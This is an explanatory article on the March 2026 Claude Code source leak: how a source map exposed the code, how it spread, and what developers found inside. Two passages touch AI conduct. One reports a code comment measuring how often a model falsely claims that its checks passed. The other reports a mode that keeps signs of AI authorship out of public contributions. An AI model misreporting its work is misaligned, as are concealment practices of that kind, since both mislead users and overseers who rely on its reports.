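# Public and developer reaction to the Claude Code source leak

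## What Claude Code is and how its source became public

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, in a routine update. Within hours developers had copied the code to other sites and begun to analyze it. Anthropic then sent a takedown notice that led the code-sharing site GitHub to disable thousands of projects. Programmers rewrote the tool in other languages, and criminals used the leaked files as bait to spread malware. People also argued about Anthropic's conduct, especially about instructions in the code that kept signs of AI authorship out of public contributions.

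### The program and the model it runs

Developers run Claude Code in the terminal, the text window where they type commands. They write a request in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands to carry it out. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a study of add-ons for the tool, describes a user who asks it to add a feature to a web service, write tests, run a security review and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the shared project).

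A language model could not do this alone, because it takes in and produces text and cannot open a file. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, gives it that ability. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) says that "An agent is a model plus a harness." The paper compares the source code of eleven harnesses and relies on a copy of the leaked files for Claude Code. A harness is built around a loop. It sends the user's request to the model along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file. The harness checks that the user's permissions allow this, reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool.

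Besides the loop, Barbaste and colleagues count six other parts: the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of several agents, and the ways for users to extend the program. None of this has to take much code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, has roughly 100 lines, and its developers reported that it solved at least 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test drawn from real software faults. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Code. The two results come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the programs, but they suggest that most of Claude Code's half a million lines serve some purpose other than solving set problems. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the size of commercial harnesses to safety, convenience and extensibility.

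The division between harness and model also determined what could leak. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, but the harness runs on the user's own computer, so Anthropic has to give a copy to everyone who installs it. Only the harness's source code leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak did not include the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

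The exposed code still belonged to a valuable product. VentureBeat (2026) put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year.

### How the code got out

Many developers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anthropic's engineers write the program in TypeScript, a stricter relative of JavaScript, then convert it to JavaScript and compress it before release. The compression merges files, removes comments and shortens names, so the code runs just as well but is hard to read.

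A source map undoes this for the company's own engineers. This debugging file links the compressed code to the readable original, so an engineer with an error report can find the faulty line. Some source maps list only positions, while others also include the complete text of the original files in a field named sourcesContent. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on release checks that uses the Claude Code leak as its main case, treats a map with positions alone as a minor leak and one with the text as a full disclosure of the source. Web developers know this risk well. The documentation for *productionBrowserSourceMaps*, a setting in the popular web framework Next.js, explains that finished builds leave source maps out "to prevent you leaking your source on the client".

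Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code went to npm with a 59.8 MB source map, cli.js.map, inside it. Most accounts date the release to 31 March. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 30 March, perhaps because it was still the evening of the 30th in California. VentureBeat reported that Chaofan Shou had announced the find on X by 4:23 am Eastern time on the 31st. The post, which linked to an archive of the files, soon drew millions of views. Most reports call Shou a security researcher, and VentureBeat adds that Shou was an intern at Solayer Labs, a blockchain startup.

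Other users put the files on GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the history of every change. Any user can fork a public repository, which creates their own copy linked to the original, or star it, which bookmarks it. The number of stars is a rough measure of popularity. Repositories with the leaked code gathered tens of thousands of forks and stars.

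Anthropic withdrew the package, though not immediately, and the public versions now jump from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89 (PiunikaWeb, 2026). AnCodepawl (2026), a blogger on the programmers' site DEV Community, wrote on 31 March that the map was "still sitting in the npm registry". (AnCodepawl gave its size as 57 MB, which is 59.8 million bytes expressed in binary units.) By the time The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, covered the leak, npm no longer offered the version, but copies had spread widely.

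Reporters disagreed about where the readable source had been. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* say the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage that held the code. Xie writes that the code was in the map itself, in the sourcesContent field. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says the map both contained the code and referred to an archive.

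The evidence suggests that the map itself contained the source. According to Penligent, people who posted copies on GitHub said that they had unpacked cli.js.map and rebuilt the source from it. They could not have done so from position data alone. As a rough check, half a million lines at forty characters each come to about 20 MB, which leaves ample room for position data in a 59.8 MB file. The claim about the archive seems to come from one person. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, which summarises a report in The Register, traces it to Shou.

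So the map very probably held the complete source, and the archive was a second route to the same files. It is less certain who made the archive. *Inside Claude Code* says that Shou decoded and published the files, and does not mention Anthropic's storage. If the archive was Anthropic's, the company made a second mistake by leaving a private store of code open to anyone with the address, but the leak could have happened without that mistake.

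Some programmers doubted that the leak amounted to much, because anyone could already download the compressed JavaScript and read its instructions to the model in plain text. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said of the code, "Anyone who really wanted that already had it." AnCodepawl similarly wrote that source maps make extracting code "trivial" rather than "painful". The doubters were partly right, but the compressed version lacked the engineers' comments, the original names and some of the code. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a developer's long reading of the files, explains that Anthropic's build process removes internal tools from the version customers receive. The leaked source still had them, along with dozens of unreleased features behind feature flags, which keep a feature off until the company releases it.

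### What went wrong

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day in a short statement to several news outlets. It called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. The description of the event is fair in the sense that nobody had broken in. Xie writes that the map contained the addresses of internal databases, but gives no example. Even if it did, such addresses are not themselves credentials.

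The statement did not specify the error, and programmers quickly suspected Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic had bought and uses to build Claude Code. Bun had an open bug report about source maps wrongly appearing in finished products. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, rejected the connection, writing "This has nothing to do with claude code" in a reply that AkitaOnRails reproduces. The bug affected the server that developers use to preview websites, which Claude Code, a terminal program, does not use.

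Sumner had an obvious interest in clearing Bun, but the bug report's title supports the denial because it names the "frontend development server". Xie still lists the bug as an aggravating factor, despite citing the report by that title. Bun may have played a smaller part in the accident, since InfoQ and AkitaOnRails both say that it produces source maps by default. That would explain why the file existed, but not why Anthropic shipped it.

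In a reply quoted in *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, also wrote that the leak was "not related to bun" and attributed it to a developer's mistake. PiunikaWeb quotes Cherny as saying that the team's release process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Cherny adds that such a failure is never one individual's fault and blames the process, the culture or the infrastructure. The planned remedy was more automation, with Claude checking the results, rather than more procedure, according to NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*.

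This is the best account of the cause because it comes from the person in charge of the product, who admits a fault but doesn't identify which step went wrong. Many articles state as fact that someone forgot a line in .npmignore, the file that lists what npm should leave out of a package. That is a sensible guess from outside, but a wrong setting in the build program or a mistake in the list of files to include would produce the same result. Checking the package's contents before publication, which npm has a command for, would have caught any of these errors.

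Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone had probably taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. He compared the usual practice at large companies to a vault that needs several keys. Anthropic denied that anyone had taken a shortcut, which is consistent with Cherny's account. If everyone did follow the normal process, the problem is in some ways worse, because that process let one mistake publish the entire source.

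Xie draws a different lesson, about "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write software and accepting the result with little review. Because Cherny had said before the leak that Claude Code wrote all of Cherny's own contributions to the program, Xie presents the leak as a failure of AI-written software. To show that an automatic check would have helped, Xie built a small imitation of the faulty package and ran a scanner on it. The scanner raised ten warnings, two of them critical, and blocked the release. This result supports the case for automatic checks, although Xie designed both the scanner and the package. The argument about vibe coding is weaker, because nothing in Cherny's account suggests that an AI wrote the packaging rules or skipped the step, and people were making the same kind of packaging mistake long before AI could write software packages.

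### The earlier exposures

Anthropic had made much the same mistake before. Nolan recalls that in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. The company removed the software and had the public copies taken down. AnCodepawl adds that Anthropic rushed to remove the file from npm, but someone recovered it from a text editor's undo history. The same post alleges another leak by the same route around September 2025, and InfoQ also says there was "reportedly" a third instance. Axios counts only two. Even by that count, whatever Anthropic changed after February 2025 did not prevent another leak.

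The other exposure had come to light only days earlier, on 26 March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public. They included a draft blog post about an unreleased model with the internal names Mythos and Capybara. The draft described the model as more capable than anything Anthropic sold and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The files came from the content management system behind Anthropic's website, so this exposure had no technical link to npm or Claude Code.

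The timing still linked the two incidents. The Hacker News called the source leak Anthropic's second major blunder within a week, and Axios wrote that it deepened doubts about security at a company that "sells itself as the safety-first AI lab". Customers had a more practical reason to care, since they give Claude Code access to their own private code. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026), a blog post of 6 April, criticizes Anthropic for asking companies to trust the tool with their source code when the company had just leaked its own.

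## The X post and how the news spread

Chaofan Shou's post on X contained a sentence, a picture and a link. The sentence began "Claude code source code has been leaked via a map file". Ludditus' *Dafuq* reproduces the post, which has the word "Code" and a web address under the sentence. According to PiunikaWeb, the address led straight to an archive of the source files. Anyone who clicked could therefore download the readable files in one go, without knowing what a source map is. One commenter whom Ludditus quotes found it "a little bit shocking" that the archive was still online hours later.

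Virtual Uncle's *Anthropic Accidentally Open-Sourced Claude Code This Morning* (2026), like VentureBeat, gives the time of Shou's post as 4:23 am Eastern. *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026*, a long blog post, gives it as 04:23 UTC, which would be four hours earlier. X encodes the creation time in every post's ID, and the ID of Shou's post, linked in AI Paper Delta's *Claude Code's source code has been leaked via a map file*, corresponds to 08:23 UTC, or 4:23 am Eastern. The blog post also says that Anthropic withdrew the package at about 08:00 UTC, which would be before Shou posted, so its timeline can't be used to judge how fast the company reacted.

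### From developers' forums to the press

Programmers discussed the leak the same day on Hacker News, a forum where users share and vote on links. (The forum is unrelated to The Hacker News, a security news site.) The discussion had 365 points, roughly one per vote, when z3n.iwnl (2026) described it in *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked via NPM Source Map*. It later reached about 2,060 points and a thousand comments.

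Users there went through the files together, and much of the later coverage derives from what they posted. alex000kim (2026), a programmer who uses Claude Code daily, spent the morning reading the comments and the source, then published a list of findings. Ludditus copied long excerpts from the list, and *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* quoted it. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which has its own coding agent, referred readers to the list for details. A finding that appears in all four sources may therefore rest on one person's reading of the code.

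The biggest discussion on Reddit was in r/LocalLLaMA, a group for people who run language models on their own computers. Kilo counted more than 3,700 upvotes there and says that members mainly wanted to know how to build something similar around open models. In r/ClaudeAI, Claude subscribers had complained for days that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. One user gave the leaked source to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reported in a post with more than 1,800 upvotes that it had found and fixed the cause. An Anthropic developer confirmed the bug but put the gain from fixing it at under 1%, according to a summary of the discussion that Ludditus reproduces.

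The general press covered the leak later. Nolan's article for Fortune is timestamped 2:15 pm Eastern, almost ten hours after Shou's post. Its headline presents the leak as Anthropic's second accident in days, and Axios reported that competitors now had a detailed list of unreleased features. Coverage on Slashdot, an older technology news site, was more like the discussion on the forums. Martin's story there, *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps*, relayed a programmer's outline of the code's architecture and drew 65 comments.

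Chinese-language writers also followed the leak closely. The headline of datayuan's *Claude Code源码泄漏* reported that developers were calling the code garbage. The article attributes the excitement to Anthropic's standing. Its new features had repeatedly sent software companies' shares down, so everyone wanted to see how the apparent leader among coding agents worked. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC covered the leak and the claw-code rewrite. Claw Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that developers in China scrambled to download and analyze copies, even though Anthropic does not offer its services there.

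### Counting the audience

Reporters and bloggers copied the post's view count at different times, so their totals differ. Black Belt News Network gives the most useful figure, more than 29 million "early on Wednesday" (1 April), because it includes a time. Other reports have no clear date. The news site Parameter gives more than 30 million, and the newsletter Rebel Markets gives the highest figure, nearly 35 million. The count rises with time, so the table lists the undated reports by size.

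| Views | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3.1 million | 31 March, a couple of hours after the post | PiunikaWeb |
| More than 16 million | 31 March, before Anthropic responded | KOCPC |
| 20.6 million | 31 March | Virtual Uncle |
| More than 28.8 million | About 1 April | The Hacker News |
| More than 29 million | Early on 1 April | Black Belt News Network |
| More than 30 million | Undated, probably 1 April | Parameter |
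| More than 32 million | Probably 1 April, since the article calls the leak "yesterday's" | Kilo |
| More than 33 million | Undated | Claw Times |
| Nearly 35 million | Undated | Rebel Markets |

A figure of 31.8 million also circulates, but its origin is unclear. It falls between the counts from Parameter and Kilo, so it probably also dates from 1 April.

The post's first 24 hours ended at 4:23 am Eastern on 1 April, close to when the 29 million views were counted. That count is about 83% of the highest known total. The share would be somewhat lower if the post kept getting views after Rebel Markets checked, but most of the views clearly came within a day.

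X counts a view each time the post appears on a signed-in user's screen, whether in a feed, in search results or on a profile, even if the user doesn't read it. The same person can add several views, so *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* is wrong to treat 16 million views as 16 million people. Far fewer users responded. Virtual Uncle reported 34,000 likes at 20.6 million views, about one for every 600, and Rebel Markets counted 3,300 comments.

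GitHub stars and forks are a better measure of interest in the code itself than views, because a user needs an account and has to go to the repository. Sharma (2026) found 1,100 stars and 1,900 forks on one copy within hours, in *Anthropic Left 512,000 Lines of TypeScript in a Public npm Package*. By the time The Hacker News counted 28.8 million views, a copy had more than 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks, or about one star for every 340 views.

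The leaked code had almost as many forks as stars, and in Sharma's early count it had more. This is unusual, because most people who like a project don't need their own copy, and popular projects normally have several times more stars than forks. Many users probably expected Anthropic to have the code removed and wanted to save it first. But forking takes only a click or two, and plenty of people who saved the half a million lines of code will never have opened them. The number who studied the files is more likely to be in the thousands or tens of thousands than in the millions.

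### Jokes and suspicions

Much of the early reaction was mockery, most often of code that an AI writes and nobody checks. Anthropic had invited this, since Boris Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of Cherny's recent contributions to the program. Kilo reports that Santiago Valdarrama, a developer with a large following on X, wrote sarcastically that everything was fine in the age of "AI-writes-everything-and-we-don't-review-anything". alex000kim quotes a reply that called the leak "the kind of mistake that sounds impossible" until one remembers that the AI probably wrote much of the code. One Hacker News user said that Anthropic should make the program open source because at least "they would finally get a pair of human eyes" on it.

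Commenters also joked about the clean-up. On the npm registry, the unpublish command removes a version of a package, while the deprecate command only attaches a warning to it. Anthropic at first used deprecate, according to AI Paper Delta, so people could still download the file. Commenters joked that the company must have asked Claude to unpublish the package and got a deprecation instead. By Cherny's account, the jokes were wrong about the cause of the leak, which was a mistake the team made in a manual step.

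Some of the jokes were about Anthropic's competitors. Sharma reports that Reddit users called the leak "Christmas morning for competitors", and the headline of IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) plays on the name of Anthropic's main rival. Some Hacker News users pointed out that OpenAI had already made Codex open source on purpose.

Some people were suspicious of the date, because Shou posted on the day before April Fools' Day. The code also contained Buddy, an unreleased animated terminal pet in the style of Tamagotchi toys. According to PiunikaWeb, notes in the files described plans for a teaser from 1 to 7 April and a full launch in May. alex000kim called Buddy "almost certainly this year's April Fools' joke". One Hacker News reader worked out how the program assigned the pets and built a website where users could see theirs early.

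Others found it hard to believe that a company known for its concern with safety had slipped up twice in a week. PiunikaWeb called the leak "yet another major embarrassment". A few people thought someone had leaked the code on purpose, and alex000kim called the leak "a bad look" whether or not that was true.

### The publicity-stunt theory

*The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* lays out the case that Anthropic leaked the code deliberately, but concludes that human error is the most likely explanation. The supposed motive was a quarrel with developers. Ten days before the leak, Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, another coding agent, which then removed its built-in login for Claude accounts. As alex000kim explains, such tools had been using Anthropic's Opus model at subscription rates instead of paying by the amount of text processed. Developers were angry, and according to the theory,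 the leak turned their anger into admiration within 48 hours by showing them how good Anthropic's engineering was.

The blog post does not measure this change of mood, and plenty of evidence contradicts it. alex000kim wrote that the OpenCode quarrel made some of the findings "more pointed", so the leak revived the grievance for at least one careful reader. The Hacker News user who wanted humans to look at the program also called it "vibe-coded garbage", and datayuan made the same complaint in a headline. Some developers admired what they saw, but Anthropic could not have counted on that because so much of the code was untidy.

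The rest of the case consists of odd coincidences, most of which have ordinary explanations. Buddy was due to appear the next day, so any leak of the current code in late March would have included it. The writer finds it suspicious that Anthropic owned Bun and had left a source map bug open for 20 days, but Bun's creator has explained that the bug did not affect Claude Code. The program ironically had a mode for keeping internal names secret, but that mode governs what Claude writes in public projects and does not inspect packages before release. The writer also suggests that Anthropic was lenient with people who kept copies online, which is hard to reconcile with the takedown notices that led GitHub to disable more than 8,100 repositories.

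A deliberate leak would also have hurt Anthropic. Competitors learned which features it had built but not yet released, and as alex000kim put it, "The strategic surprise can't be un-leaked." Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public, so looking careless would have been damaging, and giving the press a false explanation would have been worse. It could have drawn attention to Buddy or its other plans by announcing them, without exposing its code.

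*The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* also argues, less convincingly, that nobody would have timed a publicity stunt for the day attackers put malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, on npm. But Anthropic could not have known about the attack when planning a stunt, so the leak happening on the same day is not evidence either way.

The leak of February 2025 is better evidence, because it came long before the quarrel with OpenCode. Anthropic had already made this mistake once, and its release process still depends on manual steps, so it could easily make it again. This history, the harm to the company and Cherny's public admission of a mistake make it very unlikely that the company leaked the code deliberately.

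Some people suspected sabotage instead. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, one commenter wondered whether two leaks so close together came from overworked staff or from "enemy action". Another replied that it was probably a coincidence, but gave the Bun bug as a reason, which doesn't hold up. The harm to Anthropic doesn't count against sabotage, because a saboteur would want to cause it. But similar accidents have happened before, and the two leaks came through unrelated systems, one behind the company's website and the other in its software releases. A single saboteur would have needed access to both. alex000kim answered "Probably not" to the suggestion that an insider was doing this on purpose.

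## What developers found when they read the code

The leaked code ran to 512,000 lines, so few people can have read all of it. Developers instead searched for revealing keywords, opened files with promising names and left much of the rest to AI tools. A Hacker News user quoted by Ludditus advised, "Just point your agent at this codebase and ask it to find things." Another developer used Claude Code to analyze its own source and learned that it can display 188 different verbs while the user waits.

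### Who read it, and how

Alex Kim, a programmer who writes as alex000kim, published the best-known early analysis, a list of findings that Scientific American quoted. The AkitaOnRails article used Kim's list to describe Anthropic's defences against copying and took several other findings from threads on X. Its author began writing it in Claude Code and finished in Codex after using up the subscription's allowance.

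Borrowing of this kind let errors spread. Mint Security, a security firm, describes a "46,000-line query engine" and a tool definition of 29,000 lines. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) lists these files at 47 KB and 30 KB. A kilobyte holds about a thousand characters, so the query engine would average about one character per line. Someone evidently mistook the file sizes in bytes for line counts.

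Liu and colleagues published their study on 14 April, two weeks after the leak. They worked from 1,884 files of version 2.1.88 and followed one request, to fix a failing test, through the whole program. They graded their claims by evidence. The strongest are supported by a particular file and function, others by Anthropic's own documentation, and the weakest by inference or other people's analyses. They found a simple loop at the centre, as in other harnesses, with most of the code in the systems around it, such as permissions, memory and error recovery. They acknowledge that source code can't show why engineers built something or which features Anthropic had switched on for customers.

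Barbaste and colleagues examined Claude Code alongside ten other harnesses. All eleven use loops that their engineers wrote by hand, rather than a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. They also search code with ordinary text search, rather than with embeddings, which are numerical representations that allow search by meaning. Much of what struck readers of the leak as crude was therefore normal in the field. Barbaste and colleagues also mention a similar study, by Rombaut, that left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source.

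In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the source code for every outside company named in it and found more than 120. They wrote for makers of developer tools, who benefit if Claude Code displays their product's output neatly or can open their documentation without asking the user.

### KAIROS and the other unreleased agents

KAIROS, an always-on version of the agent, drew the most attention of any unreleased feature. VentureBeat reported that the name KAIROS appears more than 150 times in the code. Ordinary Claude Code does nothing until the user types. With KAIROS on, the harness sends the model a short "tick" message at intervals when no request is waiting, and the model either acts or goes back to sleep.

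According to AkitaOnRails, KAIROS postpones any action it initiates that would hold up the user for more than 15 seconds. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* lists three tools that ordinary Claude Code lacks, which let KAIROS send notifications to a phone or desktop, deliver files nobody asked for, and watch GitHub pull requests so that it can react to changes. KAIROS also keeps a daily log of its actions, which it can add to but not erase.

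Cost also shaped the design. Each tick is a paid call to the model. Calls are cheaper when they reuse a cached conversation, but Anthropic's servers keep the cache for only five minutes, so a long sleep makes the next call more expensive. Liu and colleagues add that KAIROS acts more freely when the terminal window is not in focus, which suggests the user is away. They connect this to research in which proactive assistants raised the number of completed tasks by 12 to 18%, but users liked the assistants less when they interrupted often.

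Two other features would have changed how Claude Code divides its work. In coordinator mode, one agent directs several others. According to AkitaOnRails, workers research a problem in parallel, the coordinator combines their results, and workers then write the code and check it. The coordinator's instructions forbid it to pass on a task with the words "based on your findings". It has to read the findings and specify what the worker should do. With the other feature, ULTRAPLAN, the Opus 4.6 model works on a difficult plan on a remote server for up to 30 minutes, and the user then approves the result in a browser.

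### How the program remembers

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it retains nothing from one session to the next. The harness therefore has to choose what to send it. For knowledge that should last, Claude Code uses three layers of files:

- An index called MEMORY.md is always in the model's view. Each line has about 150 characters and gives the location of some piece of information, not the information itself.
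- Topic files hold the actual knowledge, and the model opens them when it needs them.
- Transcripts of old sessions stay on disk. The program searches them for particular words but never loads a whole one.

The agent writes to the topic file before it updates the index, so a failed write doesn't leave an index entry that points to missing content. It also has instructions to treat its memories as hints and check them against the project's code, which may have changed.

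Files like these fill up with outdated and contradictory notes, and a background process called autoDream tidies them. According to AkitaOnRails, it runs only if at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since the last run and no other run is in progress. The process reads the index, looks through recent logs and transcripts for anything new, and updates the topic files, for instance by replacing "yesterday" with a date or deleting a fact that later evidence contradicts. It then trims the index to fewer than 200 lines. It has read-only access to the user's project.

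VentureBeat and Engineer's Codex present autoDream as part of KAIROS. *What the Community Actually Found Inside* (2026), an annotated list of findings, treats them as separate systems with separate flags. The code's layout supports this, since KAIROS is in a folder named "assistant" and autoDream is among the program's general services. Anthropic could therefore release the memory process without the always-on agent.

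VentureBeat called the memory design the most significant lesson for competitors. The design is sensible but simple, consisting of text files, a size limit and a rule about the order of writing. In July, Barbaste and colleagues listed the most elaborate version of each part of a harness. They cited OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for memory, and Claude Code for tools and for coordinating agents.

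A long session can also exceed the model's context limit. Liu and colleagues found that the program has five methods of shortening the conversation, which it applies in order, starting with the one that takes the least computation. It first replaces oversized tool results with references, then removes old stretches of the history, compresses smaller pieces, and shows the model a summarised view while keeping the full record on disk. If the conversation is still too long, the program has the model summarise everything so far, which engineers call auto-compaction.

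### Flags, codenames and later releases

AkitaOnRails and Engineer's Codex both count 44 feature flags, but Engineer's Codex puts the number of unshipped features at only "20+". One feature can have several flags, and engineers also use flags to test changes that users never notice, such as a new way to trim a conversation. Many readers nevertheless took the count to mean 44 finished features awaiting release. Axios wrote only that the hidden capabilities appeared to be built, not that they were ready.

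Buddy, the terminal pet, came out first. It had 18 species, rare variants, hats, and scores for qualities such as CHAOS and SNARK, and the program assigned each user a species based on their account ID. According to *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*, engineers wrote the species names as numeric codes because "capybara" was also a model codename that Anthropic's release check would have flagged. Buddy appeared in version 2.1.89, the next public release after the leaked one, with a note that it was "here for April 1st".

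Auto mode, in which a separate model judges whether an action is safe, has become far more important since the leak. Claude Code normally asks permission before a risky action, but Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of these requests, which suggests that many no longer read them. In the leaked version, auto mode was behind a flag. In September, LiteLLM, which makes software that companies place between Claude Code and the model, wrote that auto mode was already the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans and would become the general default on 25 September.

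KAIROS is harder to place. Liu and colleagues could not confirm in April that it was active in any version that customers used.

The code also contained names that Anthropic had meant to keep private. "Tengu" was the codename for Claude Code. VentureBeat matched "Fennec" to Opus 4.6, described "Numbat" as a model still in testing, and called "Capybara" a variant of Claude 4.6. That last match is doubtful, because the draft blog post that Anthropic exposed in March used the name Capybara for a new model more capable than any it sold. Undercover Mode's list of words to keep out of public contributions included "opus-4-7" as an example of an unreleased version, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

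A comment about Capybara gave the rate of false claims as 29–30% for version 8 of the model, against 16.7% for version 4. The comment accompanies an instruction to report failed tests honestly and not to imply that a check succeeded when nobody ran it, so "false claims" probably refers to an agent's reports on its own work, not to factual errors in general. VentureBeat called the increase a regression, and some readers concluded that the newer model lied nearly twice as often. The figures can't be compared with published error rates for other models without the test behind them. They show that Anthropic was measuring the problem and that a later version of a model could be worse in this respect.

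### Verdicts on the quality of the code

Critics most often cited a file named print.ts. One function, a block of code that should do one job, takes up 3,167 of the file's 5,594 lines and has conditions nested twelve deep. AkitaOnRails would split any function longer than 50 lines. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* counted 460 comments that switch off an automatic code checker, and more than 50 functions that the program still used although their names marked them as deprecated, or due for replacement. In one comment, an engineer wonders whether some added complexity "really improves performance".

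A developer who posts on X as thekitze asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade the code, and it got 6.5 out of 10. The response described the code as "staff-engineer spaghetti", meaning a tangle that skilled engineers had made while adding speed improvements, flags and usage tracking. The phrase spread widely. The score is weak evidence of the code's quality, because it is one model's answer to one person's request and no other product was graded for comparison.

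AkitaOnRails blamed the mess on AI-written code that nobody had reviewed carefully enough. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* called it normal for a product that changes quickly and said "What's unusual is that we got to see it." The second view is easier to defend. A source map contains the files but not their change history, so readers could not tell whether a person or Claude had written the long function, or how it grew. Few of them had seen the code of a comparable commercial product. The function is still a weakness, because any change to it risks breaking a distant part of the code.

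Other criticisms rested on a misreading of an engineer's note dated 10 March. The engineer recorded that 1,279 sessions had each had at least 50 auto-compaction failures in a row, and one had 3,272. Together the failures wasted about 250,000 calls to Anthropic's servers a day. Many people repeated that figure as though the waste were continuing, but the engineer was explaining a limit that is already in the leaked code. After three failures in a row, the program stops trying for the rest of the session. Anthropic had let an expensive fault reach its customers, but had measured and repaired it before the leak.

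People laughed most at the way Claude Code detects frustration. It compares what the user types with a fixed list of swear words and phrases such as "this sucks" and "so frustrating". Developers found it absurd that a company that sells language models would judge a user's mood with a word list. AkitaOnRails defended the choice because it takes little compute and gives an immediate result, which is reasonable for a check that runs on every message.

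Accounts differ on what happens after a match. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* says that Claude switches to a calmer style of reply. A developer quoted by Ludditus found that the program records the message as negative in Anthropic's usage statistics but does not change its behaviour. Scientific American also describes only logging. The logging account is better supported, because the developer names the exact value recorded. If it is right, the list is used to count how often the product annoys people, and a few misclassified messages would do little harm.

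### The claim of "zero tests"

Automated tests are small programs that check whether the main program still works after a change. *What 163K Lines of TypeScript Reveal About Anthropic's Engineering* (2026), a compilation of community findings, was among the posts that claimed Claude Code had none, with a figure of 64,464 lines of code. Having no tests would be a serious failing for a product with billions of dollars in revenue.

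The leak can't support the claim that Claude Code has no tests. A source map lists only the files that went into the finished program. Tests run on the engineers' computers before release, and customers have no use for them, so the build process leaves them out. Even a project with thousands of tests would have none in its source map.

There is also direct evidence that tests existed. According to a comment in the leaked code, reproduced in *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*, removing one character "fails an e2e test". An e2e, or end-to-end, test runs the whole program as a user would. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a later account of several faults, mentions both end-to-end tests and unit tests, which check small pieces of code. It also describes a bug that got past all of them, so the tests had gaps. Nobody outside the company can judge from a source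 map how thorough the tests were.

### The patch for the token drain

The clearest practical result of the leak came from the Reddit user who gave the code to Codex. "Codex found and fixed this, not me," the user wrote.

The fault involved caching. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. To avoid repeating work, Anthropic's servers store the text they have already processed, and Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. This works only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one. If something near the beginning changes, the servers must process everything after it again at full price.

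When someone closed a conversation and resumed it later, Claude Code dropped from the saved history its records of which tools it had already described to the model. It then described every tool again, so the text no longer matched the earlier text and the stored work could not be reused. Codex fixed this with two lines that kept the records. The published patch uses shortened names such as "db8", which come from the compressed program, so the user seems to have found the fault in the readable source and then corrected the installed copy.

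*Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* gives measurements in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Before the patch, at the fifteenth exchange of a conversation, the servers reused 15,451 tokens and processed 42,970 new ones, a reuse rate of 26%. After the patch, at the third exchange of another conversation, they reused 57,684 and processed 611 new ones, a rate of 99%. If reused tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the second request would cost about a seventh as much as the first. The exact saving is uncertain because the figures come from different points in the two conversations, but such a large change in reuse is hard to explain without the patch.

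The Anthropic developer who put the gain at under 1%, apparently Boris Cherny, may still have been right. The fault was costly for people who resumed long conversations, but most requests may not have involved a resumed conversation.

The fault could be found without the leak. By 31 March another Reddit user had reported that resuming a conversation broke the cache, and that the standalone version of the program had a second caching fault. PiunikaWeb wrote that the two could make a conversation cost 10 to 20 times more than expected. According to Coinlive, a developer had found them by taking apart the 228 MB program file and watching its network traffic, and Anthropic had accepted the report as a regression, a fault introduced by a newer version. The resume fault was very probably the one that Codex repaired. Still, the readable source made the search much easier for someone who by their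 own account only knew "how to ask the right questions".

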